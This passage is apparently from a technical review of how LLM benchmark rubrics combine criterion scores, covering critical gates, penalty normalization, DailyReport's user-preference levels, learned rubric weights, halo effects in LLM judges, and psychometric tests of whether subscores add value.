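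*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web-search tasks, has rules for such cases. Its rubrics are trees, like those in PaperBench, but some requirements act as gates. If a *critical* requirement fails, the part of the task it belongs to scores 0. *Non-critical* requirements earn partial credit. For a part of the task *v*, the score is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical child scores below 1} \\ \text{mean of the non-critical children} & \text{if all critical children score 1} \\ 1 & \text{if all children are critical and score 1} \end{cases}$$

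Suppose the list is critical, and the strengths and weaknesses are not. The response about the wrong universities scores 0 and the one that leaves out the weaknesses scores 0.5, so the two are now in the right order. The correct list earns no points of its own because the designers treat critical requirements as preconditions rather than progress.

The benchmark also has *sequential* requirements, where a failure at one step rules out credit for the later ones. The designers' example is a task to find a specific paper and then its first author's email address. If the agent finds the wrong paper, checking the address is pointless. Suppose the three parts of the university query were sequential and non-critical. A response with the wrong list would still score 0, but the response that left out weaknesses would score 0.67, because the list would now count towards the average.

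Gates make the rubric's exact wording very important. If the critical requirement is "lists the right universities with their correct ranks", a single wrong rank reduces the whole response's score to 0. It would be better to make the choice of universities critical and the ranks non-critical. Mind2Web 2 allows partial credit only where partial success is useful to the user, so a response that finds a sofa within the buyer's size limit but over budget earns nothing.

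A gate can also destroy the information that dimension scores are supposed to provide. *Interlock* (2026), which scores agents on long tasks, multiplies each criterion's verdict *m* by the adjusted verdicts on the criteria it depends on, the set *D*:

$$\tilde{m}_i = m_i \prod_{j \in D_i} \tilde{m}_j$$

If the analysis of the universities depends on the list, a wrong list turns every later verdict into 0. This is reasonable for a total score, but a factuality score computed from the adjusted verdicts would also be 0, even though all the facts about strengths and weaknesses were correct. The cascade avoids this by removing an undelivered subtask from both the numerator and the denominator, while Interlock's rule keeps it in the denominator. A benchmark can use the adjusted verdicts for its total and the original ones for its dimensions if the judge has graded everything. By default, Mind2Web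 2 doesn't grade requirements behind a failed gate, which saves time and money but leaves no original verdicts for them.

Someone also has to decide which criteria depend on which. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) sorts criteria by role before proposing any dependencies. A core criterion can be a precondition for other core criteria, for extras or for penalties, but an extra can never be a precondition for a core criterion, so a missing comparison table (an extra) could not cancel the credit for a correct list (a core criterion). Some criteria only determine whether others are relevant. For example, a warning about medical uncertainty matters more when a response gives clinical advice.

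Gates also magnify grading errors. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, failing any mandatory criterion gives a score of 0. Passing them all earns 0.40, and the remaining 0.60 comes from less important criteria. A single mistaken verdict on a mandatory criterion can therefore change the score by 0.40 or more. *DeliverBench* (2026) gives its fatal criteria a weight of zero and checks them separately, so a reader can see both whether a piece of work is unacceptable and how good the rest of it is.

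### Category scores with penalties

Penalties cause a different problem when a benchmark calculates scores by category. Akyürek and colleagues divide their legal and financial criteria into categories such as accuracy, handling uncertainty and following instructions. On some tasks, every criterion in a category is a penalty, so the usual formula has no positive points to divide by.

Adding the largest possible total penalty, *N*, to the numerator and denominator, as in the earlier example, solves this too. The denominator becomes *P* + *N*, where *P* is the sum of the category's positive weights, so scores range from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. If a category has only two penalties, of 8 and 4 points, *N* is 12, and a response that incurs only the 4-point penalty scores (−4 + 12) / 12, or 0.67.

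The normalized scores showed strengths that the total scores did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the top four models overall but followed instructions very well in both law and finance. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning led by a large margin on disclosing legal and ethical risks, but GPT-5 beat it by more than ten percentage points on legal procedure.

Comparing one model's scores across categories is riskier, because the correction gives a blank response a score that varies by category. A blank response earns no points and incurs no penalties, so its normalized score is *N* / (*P* + *N*). In a category with 10 positive points and no penalties, that is 0. With 10 positive points and 10 penalty points it is 0.5, and with only penalties it is 1. A model with 0.6 for accuracy and 0.5 for practical advice may therefore be worse at accuracy, if the accuracy criteria include many more penalties. Publishing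 the blank-response score beside each category score would let readers see how much of a model's score came from what it wrote.

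## Combining subtasks by what matters to users

When the three subtasks of the university query count equally, the response about the wrong universities ties with the one that leaves out the weaknesses. Han and colleagues break such ties with an overall user-preference score from 1 to 4, which depends on how much a user would mind if each subtask were left out.

### Imagining one part missing

The four levels describe how helpful a user would find the whole response. A level 1 response (unhelpful) misses the user's core needs and is almost unusable. A level 2 response (deficient) meets some requirements but has significant flaws. A level 3 response (acceptable) meets the main needs with only minor flaws, and a level 4 response (perfect) has almost no errors.

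Each task's writers set the importance of its subtasks one at a time. For each subtask, they imagine a response that satisfies everything except that subtask and estimate which level it would deserve.

| Level if only this subtask is missing | Importance | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, unhelpful | P0 | The list of universities |
| 2, deficient | P1 | The strengths; the weaknesses |
| 3, acceptable | P2 | Links to the universities' websites, if the user had asked for them |
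| 3, but 2 if several such subtasks are missing | P2(a) | Tuition fees and living costs, if the user had asked for both |

The examples are guesses at what the creators would choose. The letter in P2(a) stands for a group of subtasks, and a task can have several groups.

This question is probably easier to answer than "How many points out of 100 is the list worth?", because the creators can picture the response. It also captures some of the dependence between subtasks, since the creators would rate the list P0 without having to record which subtasks rely on it. But the method covers only complete omissions. It doesn't measure how much a user would mind three wrong ranks, and it covers two subtasks failing together only within the P2(a) groups.

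### From subtask scores to a level

Each subtask first gets a single score, *o*, from its instruction-following, factuality and rationality scores:

$$o_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{ins}_k\,(\mathrm{fac}_k + \mathrm{rat}_k)$$

Suppose a response discusses the weaknesses of only some universities (0.5 for instruction following), the checker confirms 80% of its claims about them (0.8), and its reasoning is sound (1). The weaknesses subtask then scores ½ × 0.5 × (0.8 + 1), or 0.45.

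The algorithm then computes two averages. The first, *c*₀, is the mean score of the P0 subtasks, or 1 if there are none. The second, *c*₁, is the mean over the P1 subtasks and the P2(a) groups, where each group counts once, through its own mean. These rules then apply in order:

1. If every subtask scores exactly 1, the response gets level 4.
2. Otherwise it gets level 1 if *c*₀ is 0, if *c*₁ is below 0.3, or if both are below 0.5.
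3. Otherwise it gets level 3 if *c*₀ is at least 0.5, *c*₁ is at least 0.7, every P1 subtask scores above 0, and at least one P2(a) subtask scores above 0.
4. Any other response gets level 2.

Plain P2 subtasks matter only in the first rule. The table applies the rules to six responses to the university query, where the list is P0 and the two analyses are P1.

| Response | List | Strengths | Weaknesses | Plain average | Level |
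|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong universities | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| No weaknesses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| List only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Half right throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Some errors in the analyses | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Everything right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 4 |

The first two rows are the previously tied responses, now in the right order. The fifth row is surprising because a perfect list with two mostly correct analyses sounds acceptable.

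### Where the rules contradict the definitions

That response gets level 2 because rule 3 requires a P2(a) subtask with a score above 0, and this task has none. If the user had also asked about tuition fees and living costs, and the response had scored 0.7 on each, its *c*₁ would fall from 0.80 to 0.77, but its level would rise to 3.

Under the printed rules, a response to a task without P2(a) subtasks cannot get level 3. If it misses one plain P2 subtask and is otherwise perfect, it gets level 2, although such a response is acceptable by the definition of P2.

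A task with several groups has the opposite problem. One satisfied subtask in any group is enough for rule 3, so a response can skip another group and still reach level 3. Requiring a score above 0 in every group would fix both problems, because a task without groups would pass automatically.

Averaging the P0 subtasks causes another contradiction. If the creators had rated both the list and the weaknesses P0, a response that left out the weaknesses would reach level 3 with a *c*₀ of 0.5, even though missing either subtask makes the response unhelpful by definition. Using the lowest P0 score would avoid this. The cut-off at exactly 0 is also fragile. If one claim out of 50 in the wrong list were right, *c*₀ would be 0.02 and the response would move up to level 2.

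The subtask formula doesn't specify what to use in place of a missing score. This affects the running example, where the list involves no reasoning and so has no rationality criterion to score.

| Missing rationality score | Perfect list | Completely wrong list |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counts as 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drops out, so factuality counts in full | 1 | 0 |

With the first option, even a perfect response to the university query could not reach level 4. With the second, the response about the wrong universities would score above level 1, so the score would fail on the example that Han and colleagues use to justify it. Only the third option gives sensible results, and the worked cases rely on it. A subtask with neither criterion, such as a word limit, could keep its instruction-following verdict.

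Even when a subtask is scored on both factuality and rationality, sound reasoning can partly make up for false facts. If every fact about the universities' weaknesses is wrong but the conclusions follow from them, the subtask scores 0.5, whereas multiplying the two scores would give 0. The released code may handle these cases differently from the printed version, so the code is worth checking before reusing the score.

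### Seventeen systems below "acceptable"

The 17 systems scored between 2.17 (Qwen Deep Research) and 2.89 (GPT-5.4 with search tools), all below the acceptable level of 3. Han and colleagues conclude that current systems fall short of users' expectations.

The typical response can be acceptable even when the average is below 3. GPT-5.4 would score 2.89 if 89% of its responses were at level 3 and the rest at level 2, or if about 45% were at level 4 and the rest at level 2. With that average, the share of acceptable responses could be anywhere from about 45% to 95%. The true figure is probably towards the upper end, because level 4 requires the checker to confirm every claim in every subtask, which is much stricter than "almost no errors". If the evaluation followed the printed rule about P2(a) subtasks, that rule lowered the averages further.

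The team also reports each system's pass rate, the share of subtasks on which it met every criterion. Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools has a lower pass rate than Grok 3 Deep Research (26.1% against 30.1%) but a higher user-preference score (2.79 against 2.48). Han and colleagues explain that a system can pass fewer subtasks and still score higher if it satisfies more of the important ones.

Near misses could also explain the difference. A subtask with one unconfirmed claim out of ten counts as a failure in the pass rate but loses little in the subtask score. Multiplying a system's instruction-following score by the average of its other two dimensions gives a rough estimate of its mean subtask score. This estimate is 0.79 for Claude and 0.75 for Grok, so Claude would probably lead even if every subtask were equally important.

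Ranking all 17 systems by this estimate gives nearly the same order as the user-preference score, with the same top three and a rank correlation of 0.91. The importance levels and thresholds therefore seem to have little effect on the overall ranking. The biggest exception is Grok, which falls from seventh on the estimate to thirteenth on user preference. It had the lowest instruction-following score, and under rule 3 a response that completely misses a P1 subtask can't reach level 3.

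### Do the levels match people's ratings?

To validate the score, Han and colleagues sampled 300 subtasks, gave people the reports and the subtask results, and asked for an overall rating from 1 to 4. The ratings agreed closely with the computed levels (weighted kappa 0.859). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Weighting penalizes confusing level 1 with level 4 more than confusing level 3 with level 4.

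The raters saw the subtask results, which weakens this test. Someone who has just read that the list scored 0 is unlikely to call the response acceptable. The high kappa shows that people combine subtask results in much the same way as the algorithm, but real users see only the report. A user who didn't check the ranking might be pleased with an analysis of the wrong universities. A stronger test would withhold the subtask results and compare raters who had time to check the facts with raters who didn't.

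The validation also doesn't compare the rule with a simpler one. Since a rough average reproduces most of the ranking, a plain average divided into four levels might match the ratings almost as well.

The task creators set the importance levels by guessing what users would miss. They based their guesses on trending posts and users' comments, but the validation didn't ask users to rate importance independently. The 100 tasks in *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, all originate from real user requests, but a request seldom states which part matters most, so someone still has to guess.

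### What point weights cannot express

Most of the benchmarks described earlier use point weights to reflect each criterion's importance. The weights are easy to understand, and every improvement on a weighted criterion raises the score.

However, no weights for the three subtasks can reproduce the levels in the worked cases. Let *w* be the list's share of the total weight. A response with only a correct list scores *w*, one with everything except the list scores 1 − *w*, and one that is half right throughout scores 0.5. The algorithm puts the half-right response at level 2 and the other two at level 1. A weighted average could match that order only if *w* and 1 − *w* were both below 0.5, which is impossible because they add up to 1.

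Whether this is an advantage of the algorithm depends on the user. Someone drawing up a shortlist of universities might much prefer a correct list without any analysis to a response that is half wrong in every part. A weighted average that gives the list more than half the points would reflect that preference better. Researchers could settle the question for a given task by showing people such responses and asking which they prefer.

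### Learning the weights from people's ratings

Another way to set the weights is to collect overall ratings and train a model to predict them from scores for separate qualities. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) did this for conversations between people and AI assistants about Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation. Eight were about particular qualities, such as conciseness and the suitability of citations, and the ninth was how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4.

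The researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to each possible answer. They then trained a small neural network to turn these probabilities into a prediction of how a particular person would rate the conversation. Its first layer is

$$z = \sigma\big((W + W^{a})\,x\big)$$

Here *x* contains the probabilities and a constant, *W* is a set of weights shared by all raters, *Wᵃ* is an adjustment for rater *a*, and *σ* is a fixed nonlinear function. The later layers also combine shared weights with personal adjustments. The network outputs a probability for each rating, and the predicted rating is the average of the ratings weighted by these probabilities. If the probabilities for ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the prediction is 2.9.

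For the training data, 24 people gave 741 ratings of 250 machine-generated conversations. For the test, 13 of them held and rated 223 real conversations with the assistants. The table shows the root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) and the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

| Method of predicting satisfaction | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
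| GPT-3.5's own overall rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Personalised network, overall question only | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network with all nine questions, not personalised | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Network with all nine questions, personalised | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the person's own answers to the eight specific questions | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Guessing the average rating every time would give an error of 0.82, and GPT-3.5's own overall rating was less accurate than that. Adding the eight specific questions reduced the error substantially. The last row suggests that better answers to those questions would reduce it further, though GPT-3.5 was old by the time the study appeared, and a newer judge might already provide them.

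Personalisation also reduced the error, but the network may have learned what each person values or just how generously they rate. Another of the team's experiments, in which the network had people's own answers to the specific questions, helps to separate these explanations. Full personalisation reduced the error from 0.389 to 0.289. Adjusting only for each person's use of the rating scale reduced it to 0.302, which is 87% of the improvement, and produced half of the improvement in correlation. Knowing that a rater is generous helps predict their rating, but it doesn't show which of two responses they would prefer.

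The published errors and correlations are also hard to reconcile. On the machine-generated conversations, the network's error was 0.40, while a constant guess had an error of 0.82. A correlation calculated across all the ratings together would have to be at least 0.87, but the reported correlation is 0.40. The numbers could be consistent if the team calculated the correlation separately for each rater. In that case, the network was much better at predicting how generous each rater was than at predicting which conversations that rater liked.

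Learned weights have practical drawbacks too. Each person rated about 31 training conversations on average, and the network has no personal adjustment for someone whose ratings it wasn't trained on. Its weights are also harder to inspect than a P0 label or a ten-point criterion. The researchers removed the questions one at a time to find out which mattered. Removing the question about whether the assistant gave citations lowered the correlation from 0.350 to 0.075, while removing the question about redundancy barely changed it.

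Hashemi and colleagues advise developers not to make user satisfaction their actual goal, because a satisfied user may still have received false information. In their test, an automatic estimate of the share of factually correct sentences had a correlation of only 0.22 with satisfaction. The correlation may be low because the estimate was poor or because people did not notice the errors. A score fitted to satisfaction would therefore need a separate check on factuality.

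### Letting users write the rubric

Users can also decide for themselves what matters. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, describe a writing tool in which the user writes the criteria, describes between three and six quality levels for each, and assigns weights that add up to 100. GPT-4.1 chooses a level *s* for each criterion, and if the rubric has *L* levels, the overall score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k}{L}$$

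In the team's example, four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25. A text at levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5 scores 56 out of 100. The lowest level is 1, so the worst possible text scores 20 with five levels and 33 with three. Totals from two users' rubrics are therefore not comparable if the rubrics have different numbers of levels.

The tool explains why the text received its level rather than a higher one, and suggests edits that would raise it. It also grades the rubric itself on three qualities: whether the criteria suit the task, whether the levels are distinct, and whether the wording is descriptive. These checks can reveal a vague criterion, but only the user knows whether creativity should be worth 20 points.

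Users may not know in advance what matters to them either. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which evaluators added, split and revised criteria as they saw more outputs, so their tool lets users edit the rubric after trying it. The DailyReport creators set importance by imagining responses, and Han and colleagues don't say whether the creators revised it after seeing real ones. A trial with a few real responses might show, for example, that users mind a missing link more than the creators expected.

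In experiments with 48 people revising essays and 36 people writing rubrics, participants found iRULER more helpful and closer to their own judgment than a read-only rubric or general written feedback. The scores for their work also improved most with iRULER, but an LLM assigned those scores. The people revising essays used a rubric the researchers had chosen, and only six people tried the full cycle of writing, applying and revising their own rubric, so the experiments are better evidence that the tool's feedback helps than that people's own weights are accurate.

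The model also graded imperfectly. On 640 essays that experts had already scored, the weighted kappa between its scores and the experts' was 0.68 for the total and 0.52 to 0.66 for individual criteria. A user could choose the right weights and still get a misleading total because the model's verdicts on the criteria were wrong.

### When users disagree

Personal rubrics suit someone improving one text, but a public benchmark needs a common scale for ranking systems. Suppose one applicant rates information about the universities' weaknesses P1, while another, who mainly wants the list of universities, rates it P2. The level definitions make a response that omits only the weaknesses deficient for the first applicant and acceptable for the second. The average level, 2.5, describes neither applicant's experience.

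A benchmark could publish separate results for different kinds of user, if it had enough people of each kind to estimate what they wanted. It could also publish the subtask scores and let readers set the importance levels. This would require no new grading, because the importance levels are applied only after the judge has finished. A university adviser and an applicant could then use the same verdicts to rank the systems differently.

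Readers would still need the subtask scores after choosing their levels. The response that leaves out weaknesses and the one that is half right throughout both get level 2, but the first needs a new section and the second needs corrections everywhere. A single level can also hide progress. In the version of the query with tuition fees and living costs, the response with some errors in its analyses reached level 3, and it would stay there even if its developer reduced the errors until every subtask scored 0.99. A response could also fall from level 3 to level 2 because *c*₁ dropped from 0.70 to 0.69, without any change that a user would notice.

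## Checking that the dimensions measure different things

Subscores help a developer only if they measure different things. A developer who sees low scores for factuality and rationality will look for two problems, but there may be only one. If the judge lowered both scores because of the response's clumsy prose, the second score repeats the first, which is an example of the halo effect.

Han and colleagues describe their three dimensions as "strictly orthogonal", meaning that they don't overlap. Checking facts on the web and leaving them out of the rationality judgment were sensible ways to keep the definitions separate, but only data can show whether the scores also vary independently.

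### Five criteria that move together

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for this problem in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. For each question, a judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer. The team had the judge compare them on five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style) and then overall, each time choosing from five options that ranged from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The judge gave all six verdicts in one call. In the prompt, the team told it not to mix criteria. For example, an answer should not lose marks for correctness because it was incomplete.

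The instruction had little effect. Across four judges, most rank correlations between criteria were above 0.93, where 1 means two criteria produced the same order.

The team also measured how well the criterion scores accounted for the overall verdicts. They fitted a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the overall score from the five criterion scores:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

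Here *o* is the overall score in judgment *i*, *f* is the score on criterion *j*, the *β*s are the fitted weights and *ε* is the part that the weights can't predict. The quality of the fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where *ô* is the predicted score and *ō* is the average. An *R*² of 1 means that the criteria fully account for the overall verdicts, and 0 means that the prediction is no better than guessing the average every time. The team also fitted a more flexible version, which adds squares and products of the criterion scores, and counted whatever this version couldn't predict as unexplained.

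| Judge | Explained by a weighted sum | Explained by the flexible version | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 55% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 46% | 48% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 37–38% | 39–40% | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 26% | 29% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 7–10% | 10–13% | 87–90% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their own rubric. That is probably right for the worst cases, but some of the unexplained variance arises because the prompt told the judge to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question. A judge that scored a maths problem only on correctness and a poem only on style would be following the prompt, yet a regression with one set of weights for all 500 questions would fit its verdicts badly. Missing data may also contribute. With reasoning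 off, the team couldn't extract 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's verdicts and recorded them as ties.

The two findings are compatible if the correlations compare rankings of whole models while the regression predicts single judgments, which contain much more random error. Otherwise they seem to conflict, since any one of five nearly interchangeable criteria should predict the overall verdict well. When the team converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which pool each model's wins and losses, the weighted sum explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues say that the ratings hide the judges' uncertainty. But pooling hundreds of judgments also cancels random error, and a good fit is easy to get with only about a dozen models. The flexible version has 21 coefficients, so if each model supplies one data point, it will fit any ratings perfectly.

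In a follow-up, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) treat the square root of the unexplained share as a measure of bias. For GPT-4o-mini, this would be √0.262, or 0.51. They found that this measure was usually much larger than the bias from changes in an answer's formatting. But if part of the unexplained share comes from sensible changes in the weights, not all of it is bias.

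This matters when a benchmark takes its ranking from a holistic call and its criterion scores from other calls. A low *R*² would then be a warning that the criterion scores don't explain the ranking. Benchmarks that calculate the total from the verdicts, as DailyReport does, aren't affected, because the verdicts fully determine the total.

### Good systems tend to be good at everything

The high correlations between criteria are weaker evidence of halo than they look. Feuer and colleagues compared models including GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. A fair judge would prefer GPT-4's answers for their correctness, completeness and style, so the judge's scores on those criteria would be highly correlated even without halo. The same judge's scores would probably be less correlated for equally capable models, because more of the differences between them would come from their particular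 strengths.

The rubric itself adds to the overlap. Its definition of correctness includes following the user's instructions on style and formatting. Its definitions of correctness and conciseness both include the guidance that short answers typically score higher. A judge that followed these definitions would give correlated scores even if it otherwise kept the criteria separate.

Feuer and colleagues also had the judge score correctness, conciseness and style each in a separate call. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so the similarity of the rankings doesn't depend on putting all the criteria in one prompt. This is consistent with some models being better at everything, but it doesn't rule out a halo effect, because the judge could form the same general impression in each call.

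### Taking out overall quality

A researcher can separate halo from real quality by estimating how good each response is overall and examining what remains in the scores after accounting for that estimate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with 2,377 essays and 12 LLM judges, including several versions of Claude and Llama. The essays included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five writing skills. The other 1,400 were English school essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

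The analysis uses a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying human examiners:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that a judge gives score level *k* instead of the level below. These odds rise with the essay's overall quality *θ* and fall with the judge's severity *α* and the difficulty *δ* of the skill. The remaining terms account for repeated scoring (*ρ*) and the difficulty of reaching each level (*τ*). The fitted model predicts every score, and the residual is the actual score minus the prediction.

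Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 points for each of two skills, and the judge gives 160 for both. Each residual is +40. If a judge that scores one skill higher than predicted also tends to score the same essay's other skills higher than predicted, its residuals are correlated. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average of these correlations.

On the Portuguese essays, the 12 judges had a mean residual halo of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The raw correlations between their scores for different skills were much higher, with each judge's average falling between 0.48 and 0.79. Much of the raw correlation therefore arose because some essays were better all round.

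To check whether 0.26 is high by human standards, Sunkavalli compared it, as planned, with the halo of trained raters who had scored two sets of the English essays. The raters' halo was close to zero on one set and 0.26 on the other, averaging about 0.15. The LLM judges' halo was higher than this average by slightly more than 0.10, the threshold Sunkavalli had set. But the raters and the LLMs had scored different essays on different skills, so Sunkavalli then had the LLMs score the raters' essays on the same traits.

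| Residual halo on the same essays | Set 7 | Set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, median (range) | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) |
| The two human raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No LLM judge showed more halo on either set than the more halo-prone of the two people, so there is no credible evidence that these judges have more halo than trained raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because this second comparison was not pre-registered.

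The measure is also unstable. The same human raters had a halo of 0 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included the LLMs. A likely reason is that the model estimates each essay's overall quality from everyone's scores, and there are many more LLMs than people, so the estimate mostly reflects the LLMs' scores. A person who has a higher opinion of an essay than the LLMs do will then have positive residuals on every trait, which looks the same as halo. Real links between skills can also remain in the residuals. For example, if writers who spell well also tend to punctuate well, adjusting for overall quality won't remove that link.

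A judge that matched people on halo still wouldn't give trustworthy separate scores, because people's scores also contain halo. A practical remedy is to score each skill in a separate call. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 essays. Halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The test was exploratory, and some of the reduction may be due to chance variation between calls, which weakens any correlation. The result would be more convincing if each score also came closer to people's scores for the same skill.

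### Criteria inside the scoring model

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate criteria inside the model that does the grading. They studied 25 small open-weight models on answers from a Taiwanese university English test, using the following procedure:

1. Llama 3.3 rewrote 26 strong answers to make them worse on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. This produced 104 damaged versions. Two trained graders compared each version with its original and always identified the right criterion.
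2. For each criterion, the team subtracted a grading model's average internal activity on the damaged answers from its activity on the originals. The result is a "direction" that roughly represents better grammar, for example.
3. They added a direction to the model's activity while it graded a damaged answer, and measured how much its score changed.

On the two longer writing tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct, so the models represented some of the difference between, say, grammar and the relevance of an argument. But adding the grammar direction to an answer with damaged grammar raised the score hardly more than adding the vocabulary direction did. On average, the direction that matched the damaged criterion raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a non-matching one, on a scale of up to 6. That difference was about 2% of the matching direction's effect.

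Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria share one main control inside the model. However, their experiment is of limited relevance to dimension scores because it measured only a single score for the whole answer. In a total that adds grammar and vocabulary, an extra point for either raises the result by the same amount, so a model that kept the two criteria entirely separate could produce the same finding. A better test would have the model score grammar and vocabulary separately and check whether the grammar direction raised only the grammar score.

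The models were also weak graders. None had more than about 10 billion parameters, none had been trained to follow instructions, and the median correlation between their scores and the human scores was 0.41. Even among the seven whose scores agreed best with the human scores, the matching direction's advantage was about 2%. But the study can't show how a much stronger judge, such as the one Han and colleagues used, represents its criteria.

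### Factuality and rationality in DailyReport

The published DailyReport scores allow a rough check on the claim that the dimensions are orthogonal. Across the 17 systems, factuality and rationality have a correlation of 0.53. With so few systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 (almost no relationship) to 0.80 (a strong one). The real uncertainty is greater because six models appear twice.

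The correlation of 0.53 depends heavily on three systems. The two versions of GPT-5.4 have the two highest scores on both dimensions, and Qwen Deep Research has the lowest on both. The correlation falls to 0.26 without the GPT-5.4 versions and to −0.11 without all three. Removing the most extreme systems often weakens a correlation, so these drops don't show that the true correlation is zero.

Even a precise figure of 0.53 wouldn't demonstrate a halo effect, because GPT-5.4 may be better at both finding facts and reasoning from them. DailyReport's fact-checking also gives some protection against halo effects, since well-written prose can't easily lead a judge to raise the share of claims that the web supports.

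The team could get much better evidence from the 2,550 individual responses (150 tasks for each of 17 systems). For each response and dimension, they could subtract the system's average and the task's average, which would remove the effects of generally good systems and generally easy tasks. They could then correlate the adjusted factuality and rationality scores. A strong correlation would be a reason to inspect some responses, but it wouldn't prove halo, because it could also come from responses that were unusually good or bad all round.

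### Does a subscore beat the total?

Halo matters to someone trying to improve a judge, but someone deciding whether to publish a factuality score only needs to know whether it adds information beyond the total score. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposed a test for this in education, where a subscore covers one part of an exam, such as the maths questions.

A student's true subscore in one part of an exam, such as maths, is the average they would get over endless equivalent versions of the exam. The maths score estimates the true maths score, but so does the total, because students who do well overall tend to do well at maths. The total can be the better estimate because it includes more questions, so luck affects it less. Under Haberman's test, a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total does.

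The accuracy of the subscore is its reliability, the share of the variation in students' scores that reflects real differences instead of chance. The accuracy of the total depends on its own reliability and on how closely true maths ability follows true overall ability. If *r*ₛ is the reliability of the subscore, *r*ₓ the reliability of the total and *ρ* the correlation between the two true scores, the subscore passes when

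$$r_s > r_x\,\rho^2$$

Suppose the total has a reliability of 0.90 and the maths score 0.70. If the true correlation is 0.95, the total's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95², or 0.81, which is higher than the maths score's 0.70. A student who wants to know how good they are at maths should then look at the total rather than the maths score. If the true correlation is 0.60, the total's accuracy falls to 0.90 × 0.60², or 0.32, and the maths score is well worth reporting.

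Chance errors weaken any observed correlation, so the true correlation is higher than the one in the data. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) discusses a reading test whose vocabulary and comprehension scores had a correlation of 0.65. With reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.59, the corrected correlation is 0.92, so the two parts measured almost the same ability. Neither subscore passed, although the vocabulary part had 55 questions.

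Sinharay and colleagues also applied the test to the four subject scores from an exam for primary school teachers, which had 30 questions per subject, and only the maths score passed the test.

| Subject | Accuracy of the subscore | Accuracy of the total | Worth reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
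| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

To show what can happen with fewer questions, they divided the maths and science sections into three equivalent versions with ten questions per subject. On the first version, 373 people looked weak in maths and strong in science. On each of the other two, only about half of them did better in science than in maths, so a teacher who sent them all to extra maths lessons based on the first version would have been acting largely on chance.

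Such failures are common. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 real exams, 16 of which had no subscore that passed. Simulations suggested that, to pass, a subscore usually needs about 20 questions and a corrected correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85.

Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, give a shortcut based on simulations:

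$$\text{value added ratio} = 1.15 + 0.51\,r_1 - 0.67\,r_2$$

Here *r*₁ is the subscore's reliability and *r*₂ is its corrected correlation with the rest of the exam. A ratio above 1 means the subscore is worth reporting. If the reliability is 0.70, the correlation has to be below about 0.76 for the ratio to exceed 1.

### Applying the test to a benchmark

In a benchmark, the systems take the place of the students, and an equivalent exam would be a new set of similar tasks. For DailyReport, a simple version of the test can treat the average of factuality and rationality as the total, since instruction following hardly varies between systems. The two dimensions have almost the same spread, a standard deviation of 6.7 points. If they also have the same reliability and their observed correlation is *c*, Haberman's rule reduces to

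$$r_s > \frac{c}{\sqrt{2(1 + c)} - 1}$$

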